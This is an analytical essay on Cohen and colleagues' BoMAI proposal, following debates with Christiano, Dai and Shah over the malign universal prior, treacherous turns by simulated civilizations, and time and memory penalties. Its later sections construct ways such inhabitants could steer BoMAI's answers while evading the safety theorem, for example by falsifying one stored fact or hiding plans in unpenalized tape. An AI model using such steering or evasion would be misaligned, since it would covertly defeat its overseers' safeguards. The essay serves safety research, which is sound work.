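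Cohen bet that an efficient approximation of quantum dynamics, if there is one, has a "concise and lovely mathematical description". That description would be much shorter than an instruction to run the Game of Life until somebody in it discovers the approximation. Dai doubted that any such approximation exists in general, and expected a collection of tricks for speeding up the simulation of a human mind. If Dai is right about the tricks, a program that simulates a reasoner who finds them could be much shorter than a direct program, which has to spell out every one.

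Christiano supposes that physics takes n bits to specify and that a reasonable fast approximation takes N bits to specify directly, where N is far larger. A reasoner who knows physics can derive the approximation, so a program that contains the reasoner needs little more than n bits. If n is 300, N is 10,000 and the reasoner takes another 200 bits, the program containing the reasoner is 9,500 bits shorter than the direct one.

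Cohen first called this comparison unfair. He said that good reasoning is Bayesian updating, so the reasoner looks better only because it has already seen the evidence, and BoMAI's prior also improves after seeing it. Christiano replied that the reasoner judges an approximation by how well it matches the underlying physics, before seeing how well it predicts the data. This seems right, since an engineer can derive a good formula for a pendulum from Newton's laws without watching one swing.

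### Can a program search without a reasoner?

Cohen's better answer was that a program can do the same search without simulating a civilization. The program would start with a short, slow world-model that uses k steps per episode, then search for the best approximation that uses only log k steps. The instruction to search adds a small constant to the length of the original program. It includes no treacherous turn, and Cohen argued that "do science" must be shorter than "do science, then betray".

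Whether the prior penalizes this search depends on the version. In spring 2019, the program that wrote out a machine's description could run without penalty, which was the flaw behind Christiano's lookup tables, so even a brute-force search went unpenalized. Christiano had assumed that such a search would get almost no weight, and later noted that he had misunderstood this detail. If the prior also penalizes the search, as Cohen was considering, the search has to be efficient. Christiano asked for an efficient search that wasn't slower or longer than some goal-directed agent doing the same work. He argued that almost any specification of such an agent would do, and so would a petri dish in which one eventually evolved. Cohen had no specific algorithm to offer, but thought that a powerful heuristic search could be short, since many algorithms that people have found useful are short.

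The disagreement is about whether a program needs separate instructions to produce betrayal. If a programmer writes "do science" and then adds "betray", deleting the second instruction makes the program shorter. But if the program simulates the evolution of life, the inhabitants' goals result from that evolution, so there is no instruction about betrayal to delete. A program that produced only honest scientists might have to be longer.

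Cohen at first pictured the aliens as sampling predictions from a standard prior, which a short program could do without the aliens. Dai objected that they would concentrate on worlds that they could take over and that were worth taking over. Cohen agreed that Dai might be "more or less right". Predictions tuned to such worlds might take longer to describe without the treacherous turn than with it, since the turn is the reason for the tuning. Cohen then relied more on speed, and suggested that his assumption about the prior might need the qualifier "for sufficiently small β".

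### The cost of generality

Cohen was 75% confident that evolving life inside a simulated universe causes an "egregious slowdown". He was 97% confident that running an algorithm on a virtual machine, as the aliens would have to, makes it at least twice as slow. His general principle was that more general systems are worse at any particular task.

Christiano didn't accept that there had to be any slowdown. He argued that every program runs on some base machine, so the aliens only need a way to write code that the base machine executes directly. An exploitable bug in the simulated physics would be enough. Dai pointed out that this isn't always possible. C, for example, has no command that takes a string and runs it as fast as an ordinary C program. Cohen explained that BoMAI's world-models are Turing machines with fixed rules, so there is no base machine for the aliens to reach. Christiano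 accepted that native execution would work only for some universal machines, and said it would be fine to give up native execution for safety. Cohen's answer also holds for the later versions, since their world-models have fixed rules too.

Dai then suggested building only the most heavily used part of A into the machine's rules. Nobody inside has to arrange this. The list of world-models includes machines with every possible routine built in, and the one with the best combination of length and speed will lead. Suppose that 99% of A's steps occur in one inner loop, and that everything outside the loop runs ten times slower in B. The total is then

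0.99 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09

times as many steps, a slowdown of 9%.

Cohen replied that each built-in routine lengthens the program. A program with every routine built in is A plus a treacherous turn, which is longer than A, while a program with none is short but very slow. He asked for a concrete loop that would make a program between these extremes dangerous, and nobody in the discussion supplied one.

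The danger depends on β, as Dai said at the start. Suppose that the time penalty adds 10,000 bits to A's total. A 9% slowdown then adds 900 bits to B's, much less than B's 9,500-bit advantage in Christiano's comparison, so B leads. If the penalty per step is a hundred times as large, the slowdown adds 90,000 bits and A leads. Christiano thought that the only good arguments against the reasoners applied when the prior depended on running time and not at all on simplicity, and that more complex physics would require a larger penalty.

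### One model or a coalition

Cohen also thought the 2016 argument was much stronger against a mixture, which averages the predictions of many models, than against BoMAI. In a mixture, a team of simulated agents might take over the world with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the posterior weight. BoMAI relies on a single model, which prevents this kind of teamwork.

Suppose that a benign model has 30% of the weight and 70 simulator hypotheses have 1% each. A mixture would take most of its predictions from the simulators, but BoMAI would plan with the benign model because it has the highest individual weight. Relying on a single model can also favor a simulator. If eight benign models have 11% each and one simulator hypothesis has 12%, a mixture would be mostly benign, but BoMAI would plan with the simulator.

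Christiano didn't see how planning with a single model would help. If the argument is right, the simplest model for most possible physics contains a simulated agent. Picking the most probable model is then much like drawing one at random from the prior, because the most probable model is whichever one happens to be slightly more compressible. If 99 out of 100 leading candidates contain such agents, the chosen model probably does too.

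BoMAI is therefore safer than a mixture only if simulator hypotheses are numerous but each have little weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* concludes that simulated agents make up some influential components of the prior. That would be enough reason to worry about a mixture, but a component threatens BoMAI only if it alone outweighs every benign model.

Christiano asked Cohen whether agents of this kind would dominate the original scheme at some finite time. Cohen put the chance at about one in five, called that very high for all practical purposes, and conceded the point. His estimate was for the spring 2019 prior, which had the lookup-table problem, so it doesn't directly carry over to the memory-penalized version.

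### Can the inhabitants find the output channel?

Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021) revisited the 2016 essay and argued that the inhabitants could not control their output even if they wanted to. It used a prior that favors machines with few states, which is essentially BoMAI's 2021 prior without the memory penalty.

In his setup, the simulated universe exists on a machine's work tapes, and the machine writes its predictions on an output tape that it can't read. Nothing that the inhabitants observe depends on that tape. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally probable machine that writes a 0 and contains exactly the same inhabitants. With ten states, three readable tapes and two symbols, there are 10 × 2³ = 80 situations. In each, the machine can write a 0, a 1 or nothing, so there are 3^80 possible output rules,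 or about 127 bits of uncertainty that the inhabitants couldn't reduce by any experiment.

Christiano replied that a wrong guess about the channel doesn't produce a wrong prediction. If the inhabitants use one frequency of light to mean 1 and another to mean 0, and the channel reads them the other way round, the output is the whole history with every bit flipped. That model gets no weight, which leaves only the models in which the guess was right. The direct model faces the same uncertainty, because its output rule also has to read the camera correctly. But the inhabitants can design their signals to suit simple rules and use many channels at once, while nobody designed the camera for this purpose.

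This reply seems sound. Cohen's symmetry shows that the inhabitants can't know what any particular machine will output, but the argument requires only that their signal appear in the output of enough of the machines that contain them.

Cohen also doubted that a simulated civilization would have a motive for a treacherous turn. If its members believed that their universe kept running only because its output matched somebody's data, they would expect a treacherous turn to end it. Christiano answered that a predictor might only reason about what such a civilization would do, without anyone running the simulation. BoMAI does compute its world-models, but it lowers the weight of a model that makes a bad prediction rather than stopping it.

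Christiano also suggested that a civilization could make the attempt with a probability of 1%, which would cut the expected use of resources by a factor of 100 and add a penalty of only 7 bits. Cohen found this an odd picture of rational choice, since somebody who thinks a $100 pair of shoes is too expensive has no reason to buy it with a probability of 1% either. Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to weight. If the simulators outweigh the direct model by 1,000 to 1, halving their weight only reduces their share from 99.9% to 99.8%. Under BoMAI's rule, a model that starts with a thousandfold lead could lose 99% of its weight and still have complete control.

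Cohen eventually estimated how many bits each step would need. The ranges are those in which he gave even odds that his estimate would fall after an hour's thought:

| Step | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed life emerges | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The machine has not yet output anything | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess a channel that they can control | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to output sequences that matter to decision-makers | 15 bits | 8–35 |
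| They decide to make a treacherous turn | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| All five steps | 96 bits | |
| A direct program for sequences that matter to decision-makers | 30 bits | 18–100 |

The last row is Cohen's alternative to the simulators, a program that performs the anthropic update itself by restricting the universal prior to sequences that matter to decision-makers. On these numbers, it would lead by 66 bits. Cohen later reduced the third estimate to 25 bits, which would cut the lead to 51. Such a program contains no agents that could betray BoMAI, but it could still predict stored rewards instead of entered ones.

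Christiano thought a program that can search universes for important decisions could more easily search for signals that inhabitants had deliberately left. Cohen's preliminary view was that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Christiano also noted that the fourth and fifth estimates add up to 20 bits, which means that only one civilization in a million would make the attempt. He found this surprisingly low but not indefensible, and said his main uncertainty was whether sophisticated civilizations would be motivated to try. The ranges for the individual steps are wide enough to reverse the result, so the estimates can't settle the question.

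### Understanding a prior that one couldn't run

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different problem about computing power. The inhabitants need to understand how somebody else's predictor behaves, but they exist inside one of the many programs that the predictor considers. The simulator argument therefore requires a gap between the power needed to use a prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. The same applies to a speed prior. According to a reply in that discussion, such gaps are extremely common, because algorithms that solve the same problem nearly always vary widely in efficiency.

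The gap looks large for BoMAI because it considers an endless list of world-models, while the inhabitants only have to predict one room and guess that something like BoMAI is using their predictions. A resource penalty narrows the gap if it applies to the inhabitants' own thinking, since the universe where they do their research must then use few resources too.

### What changes when the prior penalizes memory

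A harmful model's advantage over an equally accurate benign one is the description length it saves minus the penalty for the extra memory it uses. Christiano's argument that a short program can produce capable predictors concerns only description length, as do Cohen's points that an honest search needs no instructions for betrayal and that a direct program could find important data without simulating inhabitants. A memory penalty therefore makes these arguments no stronger or weaker than any other penalty would.

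The arguments about speed don't carry over easily to memory, because a machine that emulates another may take ten times as many steps but doesn't need ten times as much tape. Its extra cells mainly hold the emulated program. The penalty for those cells can still be large. If the inhabitants discover a 10,000-bit method, it has to be on the bounded tape while the machine uses it, which adds a penalty of about 10 million bits at 1,007 bits per cell. The same method would add only about 10,000 bits if it were part of the machine's rules. A harsh memory penalty therefore reverses Christiano's comparison between n and N for long methods.

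Dai's initial worry about quantum physics is also weaker here, since an exact simulation may need only modest memory. But a direct model would still need the long address, and the 2016 argument depends on that.

The 2021 definition of Space also counts states, so a simulator hypothesis with 30 states can use five more cells than a μ with 1,000 states and still have slightly less Space.

Under the 2020 definition, a simulator hypothesis with a 290-bit advantage in description length stays ahead if it needs no extra memory cells. A single extra cell adds a 1,007-bit penalty, which would put it 717 bits behind. A civilization that did its thinking between episodes would need to store only its method on the bounded tape, and a short method might fit into cells that μ needs anyway.

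## Does the penalty reach a civilization simulated between episodes?

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues penalized only the ℓ cells of bounded tape, and in 2021 they also penalized machine states. Both versions of the prior leave use of the unbounded tape between episodes unpenalized so that an accurate model can catch up on the outside world. But a simulator hypothesis, whose predictions come from the inhabitants of a simulated universe, could use that tape too. The inhabitants could evolve, do science and make plans between episodes without lowering the model's prior weight.

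The May 2019 prior lacked this loophole because it penalized computation steps whenever the machine took them. Christiano's lookup tables exploited a similar unpenalized stage in the spring 2019 prior, but they could carry all their results into the episode. In the memory version, whatever the inhabitants work out has to pass through the ℓ cells to reach the episode.

Cohen and colleagues do not discuss this case. The constructions and cell counts below follow from their definitions but do not appear in their papers.

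### What the inhabitants have to leave on the tape

When an episode begins, the head on the unbounded tape stops and the simulated universe freezes. The machine then has to predict the whole episode from its rules and the bounded tape. The bounded tape must hold the state of the room, because what the operator types depends on it, and the machine needs a method for updating that state as BoMAI's messages arrive. When the episode ends, the machine can't reread the action tape or its own output, so the inhabitants learn what happened only from what is still on the bounded tape.

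The method can be on the tape or in the machine's rules. In the earlier made-up comparison, the simulator hypothesis was 290 bits shorter than the direct model. If the inhabitants write a 50-bit method on the tape, it fills 50 cells at 1,007 bits each, and the 50,350-bit penalty far exceeds that advantage. If the method is in the rules instead, it adds 50 bits to the program but uses no tape, so the simulator hypothesis still leads by 240 bits under the 2020 definition.

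The inhabitants write down the state of the room before each episode, so they can write down a false one. The rules then work as usual from that state, so the tape doesn't need a separate instruction to deviate, and the false state takes up as many cells as a true one would.

### Hiding the better actions

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described the model with untested false predictions in the 2019 discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. In the earlier example, the model falsely predicts a reward of 0 for action A, which would earn 0.9. BoMAI therefore chooses action B, which earns 0.7, while the mentor's best action earns 0.6.

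Shah suggested that the false zeros could also save computation. The true model has to work out the consequences of every action, while this one can output a zero immediately for any action that doesn't suit its goals. Cohen answered that the penalty counted only the computation for actions BoMAI actually takes, so skipping the others would not reduce it.

That answer doesn't apply to memory. μ has to be accurate for all actions, so its tape must be long enough for the action that needs the most memory. A model that is accurate for only a few actions might work with a shorter tape.

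The zeros themselves take almost no memory, because the machine can enter an endless loop when it reads an action that the inhabitants want to hide, and looping counts as predicting a reward of 0 from then on.

### How many cells does a plan take?

The machine still has to recognize the actions that the inhabitants want. If they choose a string of m actions in advance, and there are n possible actions at each step, storing the string takes about

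m · log₂ n

bits. For ten messages of 100 characters, with an alphabet of 27, that is 4,755 bits. Storing them in separate cells would add a penalty of almost 4.8 million bits. If the best next message depends on what the operator types, the plan has to cover several possibilities and takes even more space.

The inhabitants don't have to choose every character, though. For a single message, they could store a 20-bit number and have the machine calculate a 20-bit code from each message that BoMAI considers. The model would predict the true reward if the code matched the stored number or if the reward was no higher than the mentor's best of 0.6, and would predict 0 otherwise. About one message in a million would match, and BoMAI would send the matching message with the highest reward, as long as it was above 0.6.

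Between episodes, the inhabitants could work out, for each of the million or so possible numbers, which message BoMAI would send and what the operator would do after reading it. They would then store the number that led to the outcome they liked best. With 20 cells, they could typically get an outcome that only one number in a million would produce. The penalty for those cells would be 20,140 bits, still far more than the 240-bit lead.

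But a plan may not need cells of its own, because it can use the space where μ will later record BoMAI's messages. μ has to record whatever matters about them, since the operator remembers what he has read and μ can't reread the action tape. If every character matters, the record takes up 4,755 cells after ten messages, but these cells are empty when the episode begins. A plan for ten messages fits exactly into the same space, and each planned message becomes part of the record once BoMAI has sent it. If the mentor is in charge and writes something else, the machine can erase the rest of the plan and record his messages instead. It needs at most one more cell to mark whether the plan still applies. The cell under the stopped head of the unbounded tape could hold this mark without a penalty, if μ doesn't use that cell for anything else.

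A real operator forgets much of what he reads, so the record might be too small to hold the whole plan, though a 20-digit number would probably still fit.

### Changing one fact about the room

The inhabitants could also steer BoMAI by changing a single fact. Suppose the operator trusts a certain laboratory, and one cell in the state of the room records whether he does. Answer A relies on the laboratory's results, but answer B and the mentor's answers don't involve the laboratory.

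| Answer | True reward | Reward predicted from the false state |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The mentor's best answer | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The inhabitants flip the cell before the episode, so BoMAI gives answer B, and they flip it back afterwards. The operator's trust didn't affect anything that happened, so the model's record of the room is exactly right again. In an episode where answer A would suit them better, they leave the cell alone. The model uses the same number of cells as μ.

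The following figures compare these options under the 2020 definition. They ignore the few extra bits of rules that some of them need.

| What the inhabitants leave on the tape | Extra cells | Lead over the direct model, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A 50-bit method for updating the room | 50 | −50,060 |
| A separate plan for ten messages | 4,755 | about −4.8 million |
| A separate 20-digit number | 20 | −19,900 |
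| A plan in the space for the record of messages | 0 | +240 |
| One false fact about the room | 0 | +240 |

A smaller β makes the first three options worse and has no effect on the last two.

The result is less clear under the 2021 definition, in which Cohen and colleagues also count machine states. If μ's machine has 1,000 states and the simulator's has 1,010, the simulator uses 0.014 more cells, which adds only about 14 bits at 1,007 bits per cell. If the simulator's machine has 900 states, it uses 0.15 fewer cells than μ, and lowering β increases its lead.

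### Does Cohen's reply still work?

Shah suspected that his model would escape the proof, because the false zeros did not causally depend on any outside events that the episode caused. Cohen replied that the model is benign unless the inhabitants choose actions for their outside effects, in which case the 2019 assumption about useless computation excludes it. Shah withdrew the point after reading this reply.

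Shah's point looks right for the memory version. Before the episode starts, the inhabitants decide that they want answer B. They base this decision on a forecast of what the operator will do, and nothing he actually does later can change it. The formal definition depends on whether a reward causally descends from outside events that descend from the episode's actions, and a decision made before those actions can't descend from them.

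To count as benign, the model also has to match some feature of the real world. One candidate is "the number that the operator types, except that answer A counts as 0.2 whenever the inhabitants' calculation favors B". The definition doesn't exclude strange features, and this one depends only on what happens in the room and on the state of the world before the episode. Read literally, the definition therefore seems to classify the model as benign.

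The other half of Cohen's reply was about the penalty on the inhabitants' forecast. The 2019 prior would have penalized the computation steps in this forecast no matter when the machine took them. With a memory penalty, the forecast adds no penalty if the inhabitants finish it between episodes.

This creates a dilemma for the safety argument. If the model counts as benign, the Eventual Benignity Theorem can hold even while the inhabitants of a simulated universe choose BoMAI's messages for their effects on the outside world. BoMAI's only objective would still be its reward. If a tighter definition makes the model non-benign, the Space Requirements Assumption requires it to use more memory than μ. In the laboratory example, it uses exactly as much tape as μ, so the 2020 assumption would be false.

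The example requires a fact that doesn't affect anything BoMAI or the mentor does in the episodes when the inhabitants falsify it. Such a fact seems easy to find with a human operator, who has many beliefs that never come up in a given conversation.

### Could a harsher penalty still help?

This requirement also suggests the best defence of the memory penalty. If the operator's trust in the laboratory never affects a prediction that BoMAI tests, an accurate model doesn't need to store that trust. A harmless rival could leave it out, always predict 0.2 for answer A, and use one cell fewer than the model that flips the cell. This 1,007-bit advantage would outweigh the simulator's 240-bit lead.

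The simulated inhabitants can steer BoMAI through the tape only if the tape has room for information that the tested predictions don't determine. A small enough β favors accurate models without that room. The published theorem doesn't use this argument because it compares harmful models only with μ, which has to store everything that could matter for any action.

However, an accurate model may have spare room in some episodes because it needs that room in others. Suppose the operator asks about the laboratory in one episode out of ten, and his trust affects the reward for every answer in that episode. The harmless rival that left out this fact would mispredict those episodes. If those episodes also need the most memory, any accurate model must have a tape long enough for them, and the inhabitants can use the spare cell in the other nine. The record of BoMAI's messages leaves spare room in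 a similar way, because it is empty at the start of an episode and full at the end. In these cases, a harmless model may need as many cells as the inhabited one, and which of the two is favored then depends on program length at every β.

Cohen and colleagues also give an informal reason to expect BoMAI to be safe early on. They expect it to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They argue that this belief is enough to make it unambitious. But the steering model also predicts no reward after the door opens. The inhabitants do the planning about the outside world, and BoMAI only has to prefer answer B.

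### What happens when BoMAI tests a false prediction?

A model that predicts a reward of 1.0 for an answer that earns 0.3 loses weight when BoMAI gives the answer, but the loss can be small if the inhabitants hedge. Suppose they assign probability one half to a reward of 1.0 and one half to the true reward of 0.3. The expected reward is 0.65, which makes the answer more attractive than the mentor's best at 0.6. If μ predicts 0.3 with certainty, each such answer reduces the simulator's lead by one bit, so a lead of 240 bits would last for about 240 answers, any of which might do serious harm.

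Hiding a good answer would reduce the simulator's lead even less. The inhabitants could assign probability 3/4 to answer A's true reward of 0.9 and 1/4 to a reward of 0. The expected reward would be 0.675, so BoMAI would still prefer B at 0.7. BoMAI would never test this prediction itself. A mentor who sometimes tried unusual answers could test it, but each test would reduce the lead by only about 0.4 bits. The mentor would have to give answer A nearly 600 times to use up the 240-bit lead.

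BoMAI might also rarely call on the mentor. The proof about the mentor's actions gives a minimum for the exploration probability. If the most probable model is wrong by ε about the probability of some series of events in a mentor-led episode, the minimum is

½ · η · z³ · ε · (1 − √(1 − ε))²,

or 1 if that is smaller. Here η is the exploration constant, and z is the lowest posterior weight that the true world-model, paired with the mentor's true policy, ever has. With η = 1, ε = 1/2 and z = 0.1, the minimum is about 2 in 100,000. If a simulator hypothesis leads μ by 240 bits, z is at most 2^−240, and the minimum is below 2^−720. BoMAI might explore much more often than this, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the mentor will test the inhabitants' predictions within any useful time.

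## Is there a penalty that is both safe and useful?

The safety theorem needs a small β, but a small β also holds back the accurate models that would make BoMAI useful. Write β as 2^−b, so that each cell of bounded tape costs b bits. A model that needs Δ more cells than a cruder rival starts bΔ bits behind it. If better predictions then gain it g bits per episode, it takes the lead after

bΔ / g episodes.

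In the earlier example, where μ's machine took 1,000 bits to describe, the proof required b = 1,007. Suppose the better model needs a million extra cells and gains 10 bits per episode, giving the actual events of each episode about a thousand times as much probability as its rival. It then takes the lead after about 100 million episodes, which would take more than 11,000 years if each episode lasted an hour.

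### What BoMAI plans with in the meantime

Until then, BoMAI plans with a series of cruder models. The figures below are made up and ignore differences in description length:

| World-model | Cells | Bits lost to μ per episode | Takes the lead if b = 1,007 | Takes the lead if b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0 | 5,000 | At the start | At the start |
| Common words and phrases | 1,000 | 1,000 | Episode 250 | Episode 3 |
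| Rough model of the operator | 100,000 | 100 | Episode 110,000 | Episode 1,100 |
| Close model of the operator | 1,000,000 | 10 | Episode 10 million | Episode 100,000 |
| μ | 2,000,000 | 0 | Episode 100 million | Episode 1 million |

The first model copies coin tosses to its output tape and ignores BoMAI's actions, so every action has the same expected reward. Because Cohen and colleagues let BoMAI break ties arbitrarily, it would print arbitrary text.

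In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, when the penalty was still on time, Cohen predicted that BoMAI would far surpass human performance while still using low-fidelity models rather than μ. He pointed out that people manage with very rough simulations of one another. His prediction seems reasonable, and it applies to the memory version too. But the safety theorem covers only models that are almost perfectly accurate about the whole future. If BoMAI becomes useful at the third or fourth row of the table, it will be using models that the theorem does not cover.

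Christiano objected to this kind of mismatch in 2019 because he thought that anyone who analyzes safety in the limit should also analyze competitiveness in the limit. If an algorithm becomes safe only by becoming hopelessly uncompetitive, the limit is a poor guide to its behavior at any finite time. Cohen agreed with the principle but did not think BoMAI became safe this way.

A small β also weakens the guarantee that BoMAI will stop needing its mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities is at most

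η · Ent(w) / ( w(π^h) · w(μ) ),

where η is the exploration constant, Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, and w(π^h) is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. If μ uses two million cells at 1,007 bits each, w(μ) is below 2 to the power of minus two billion. The bound is still finite, but it would allow the mentor to take over in more episodes than anybody could ever run. The actual number might be far smaller.

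### Wei Dai's dilemma

Dai described BoMAI as useless when β is very low, smarter as β rises, and unsafe beyond some point. He asked whether any value of β would make BoMAI both safe and intelligent enough to answer a question such as how to build a safe AGI that lacks BoMAI's restrictions. Even if such a value existed, he did not see how to find it, because trial and error would be dangerous.

His question was about a time penalty, but it carries over, and for a single harmful rival the band is easy to calculate. Suppose that the harmful model saves s bits of description and needs d more cells than the useful, benign one. The benign model leads if b is greater than s/d. If people can run N episodes, the benign model overtakes its cruder predecessors in time only if b is less than gN/Δ. A safe and useful penalty therefore has to satisfy

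s/d < b < gN/Δ.

With the 290-bit saving from the earlier simulator example, a Δ of one million cells and a gain of 10 bits per episode, the result depends almost entirely on d:

| Extra cells the harmful model needs | b must exceed | Episodes before the useful model leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 29 million |
| 100 | 2.9 | 290,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.029 | 2,900 |

If the useful model's program is 1,000 bits longer than its predecessor's, the wait grows by 100 episodes. No penalty is both safe and useful if the harmful model needs no extra cells, as with a simulated civilization that falsifies one fact about the room.

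Cohen proposed to solve the search problem by trying to "approach from below", starting with a harsh penalty and relaxing it gradually. Dai replied that this still requires knowing how wide the safe and useful band is. Suppose BoMAI becomes useful once b falls below 400 and unsafe once it falls below 290. If its designers start at 1,007 and cut b by 10% at a time, the ninth cut takes them to 390, where they can stop. If they halve it each time, they go from about 504 to 252 and miss the band.

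Relaxing the penalty in small steps does not help if BoMAI becomes unsafe before it becomes useful. The designers would keep relaxing it because BoMAI's answers were still poor, until BoMAI began using a harmful model that predicted well. BoMAI's answers would then earn good rewards, so the designers might well stop there. Cohen and colleagues say that tinkering is not a viable response to existentially dangerous failures, and a badly chosen β could cause such a failure.

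### Does every β lead to the same model?

Dai also doubted that a low β would avoid the dangers of a high one, since any positive β eventually leads BoMAI to the most accurate model. If a smaller β only delays this, the same dangers could appear after a longer run.

The arithmetic supports both him and Cohen, who had answered that the penalty only needs to outweigh differences in description length. After n episodes, the leading model is the one with the smallest total

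K + bℓ + ne,

where K is its description length in bits, ℓ is its number of cells, and e is the average number of bits it loses to μ per episode. Dividing the total by b does not change the order of the models:

K/b + ℓ + (n/b)·e.

If b doubles, n must also double to keep the last term the same. Apart from the first term, BoMAI would then go through the same models in the same order at half the speed, as Dai suspected. But doubling b also halves the first term, so a harmful model benefits less at each stage from having a short program. A smaller β helps in this way only against harmful models that need more cells.

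### A floor that rises each episode

Cohen had assumed that others could improve the finite-time behavior once he had an asymptotic result. When Dai pressed him, he proposed a way to avoid most of the wait:

1. Set β to a safe value and collect enough observations for human-level performance to be possible.
2. Exclude every world-model that uses fewer than s computation steps per episode, starting with s = 1.
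3. Multiply s by a fixed factor α, greater than 1, after each episode, and stop when BoMAI reaches human-level performance.

He argued that some α well above 1 should be safe if a harmful model always takes at least a constant factor more time than the benign model that uses the same approximate simulation of the world. He added that he needed to think more carefully about what would happen.

With α = 1.1, the proposal would raise the floor from one step to 10^15 steps, Christiano's minimum for the true model, in only 363 episodes.

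A crude model can meet a floor of s steps by idling, so the floor in effect exempts the first s steps from the penalty, and all models that need fewer steps are penalized equally. Suppose that a benign human-level model needs T steps and its harmful counterpart needs 2T. While the floor is between T and 2T, the benign model gets the minimum penalty and the harmful one gets a larger penalty for its additional steps. Once the floor passes 2T, the penalties are equal and the prior favors the model with the shorter description. With α = 1.1, the floor cannot skip the range between T and 2T, but with α = 3 it can.

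The same idea works for memory if the prior waives the penalty on the first L cells and L rises over time. If L grew by 10% after each episode, it would reach a million cells in 145 episodes. That growth would be safe at that point only if the harmful model needed about 100,000 more cells than the benign one, and the Space Requirements Assumption implies only that it needs more. If L rose by one cell per episode and the harmful model needed d more cells than the benign one, the designers would have about d episodes to notice that BoMAI had become good enough and stop. Reaching a million cells would then take a million episodes, a hundredth of the wait at b = 1,007. The designers would also have to recognize human-level performance promptly.

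### Treating the best affordable predictions as the truth

Cohen gave another reason, which he called "shady", not to worry about the long wait for the true model. He suggested that, to an agent limited to k computation steps, the best approximation to the true probabilities that can be computed in k steps might as well be the truth, because the agent can't detect any finer structure. If BoMAI considered only models within that limit, the same theorems should hold with the best of those models in place of μ. BoMAI would become benign much sooner but would end up less intelligent. Cohen thought it should still be intelligent enough for practical purposes once the limit exceeded the computing power of a human brain.

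The proof does not survive this substitution, whether the budget limits steps or cells. The bound on heavy models depends on a gambler who makes fair bets, since the bookmaker's odds are the true probabilities. Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and that the affordable models put it at either 0.5 or 0.9. The model with 0.5 is the better approximation. A gambler who bets with 0.9 against its odds multiplies his money by 1.8 on heads and by 0.2 on tails, so on average his money grows by

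0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.32

per toss. With fair odds, this factor would be 1. In this example the better approximation still wins in the long run, because a few very lucky gamblers account for the high average. But the limit on a heavy model's chances of ever leading is gone.

Unlike the coin, the operator's behavior also changes over time. One crude model might do better for a thousand episodes, another for the next hundred thousand, and the first again for ten million. The lead could keep switching between them forever. Hutter's convergence theorem rules this out only when the true model is on the list.

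There is also no guarantee that the best model the memory penalty allows is benign. When memory is tight, it might be the shortcut model from earlier, which simulates a proposed experiment instead of the operator's judgment of it, giving BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world.

### Useless, or dangerous?

Cohen added that if β is safe and this reasoning fails, BoMAI will be "useless, not dangerous". He was thinking of a β so small that BoMAI keeps planning with coin tosses for a long time. In that case he is right, because a model that ignores BoMAI's actions cannot give it a reason to choose a harmful one.

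The claim is less convincing for the stages in between. A β that is safe in the theorem's sense keeps out harmful models that need more memory than μ, but it favors harmful models that need less, and those can be useful too. Suppose the shortcut model needs 10,000 fewer cells than an accurate model of the operator and, as in the earlier example, loses 0.08 bits per proposal because the operator sometimes misjudges an experiment. At b = 10, it would lead the accurate model for about 1.25 million proposals. At b = 1,007, it would lead for about 126 million, so the harsher penalty would make the dangerous period about a hundred times as long. BoMAI could be giving good research advice for all of that time.

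### Simulating a quantum world

The 2019 time penalty was particularly hard to make useful because the world is quantum mechanical. Cohen at first recalled that an ordinary computer needs only the square of the number of steps a quantum computer would take, so 100 steps would become 10,000. But a commenter found three sources that put the slowdown at exponential.

Dai concluded that β would have to be extremely close to 1. Suppose an exact simulation takes 2^100 steps per episode and gains 10 bits each episode. To lead within a million episodes, its total penalty must be below 10 million bits, which allows about 8 × 10^−24 bits per step. At that rate, a harmful model running on a fast approximation could waste 90 trillion steps per episode and lose less than a billionth of a bit. This is why the debate about alien predictors came to focus mainly on description length.

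Cohen pointed out that the slowness of the true model also makes it safe to raise β somewhat. This works against a harmful model that has to run a second exact simulation, because its 2^100 extra steps would still add a penalty of 10 million bits, but it does not work against the fast approximation. Cohen claimed only that it could cancel out some of the difficulty.

Simulating a quantum computer takes little memory, however. Take a quantum computer with 100 quantum bits that applies 1,000 gates, each acting on two of the bits. Describing its state takes 2^100 numbers, or about 10^30, but an ordinary machine can calculate the probability of a given result without storing them all. Each gate leads to at most four settings of its two bits, so there are at most 4^1000 possible histories, and 2,000 cells are enough to record which one the machine is working on. The machine calculates that history's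 contribution, adds it to a running total, and reuses the same cells for the next history. The total and the other counters need several thousand more cells. The calculation takes roughly 10^602 steps, but they don't add to the memory penalty.

At 1,007 bits per cell, 10,000 cells take about 10 million bits, whereas storing the full list would take at least 10^33 bits. So under a memory penalty, the fact that the world is quantum mechanical doesn't by itself force β towards 1.

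This method needs a starting state with a short description. The room is already in some state when the door locks, and the machine has to write that state on the bounded tape. A general state of n quantum bits takes about 2^n numbers to describe. A warm room with a person in it probably has a much shorter description, because constant contact with the surroundings destroys most delicate quantum states. The machine could then toss coins between episodes to choose one simple state from the possible ones. This method might not work if the operator brought in a quantum computer that was partway through a calculation.

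Even without the exponential memory requirement, an exact model of the room would be very large. If it needed only one cell for each atom in the operator's body (about 10^28 cells), it would take 10^30 episodes to overtake a small rival, given b = 1,007 and an advantage of 10 bits per episode. Under either penalty, BoMAI would use only approximate models.

### Harm before the limit

Cohen wrote in May 2019 that he suspected BoMAI was unambitious for its entire lifetime, and that the paper's title said "asymptotically" because that was what he had shown. Cohen and colleagues make an informal case for this in the 2020 paper. They argue that eventual safety with high probability doesn't happen by accident, so everything must be "conspiring to make the agent unambitious" from the start. They also expect BoMAI to learn early that rewards stop when the door opens, and suggest that mentor-led episodes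 could reinforce this.

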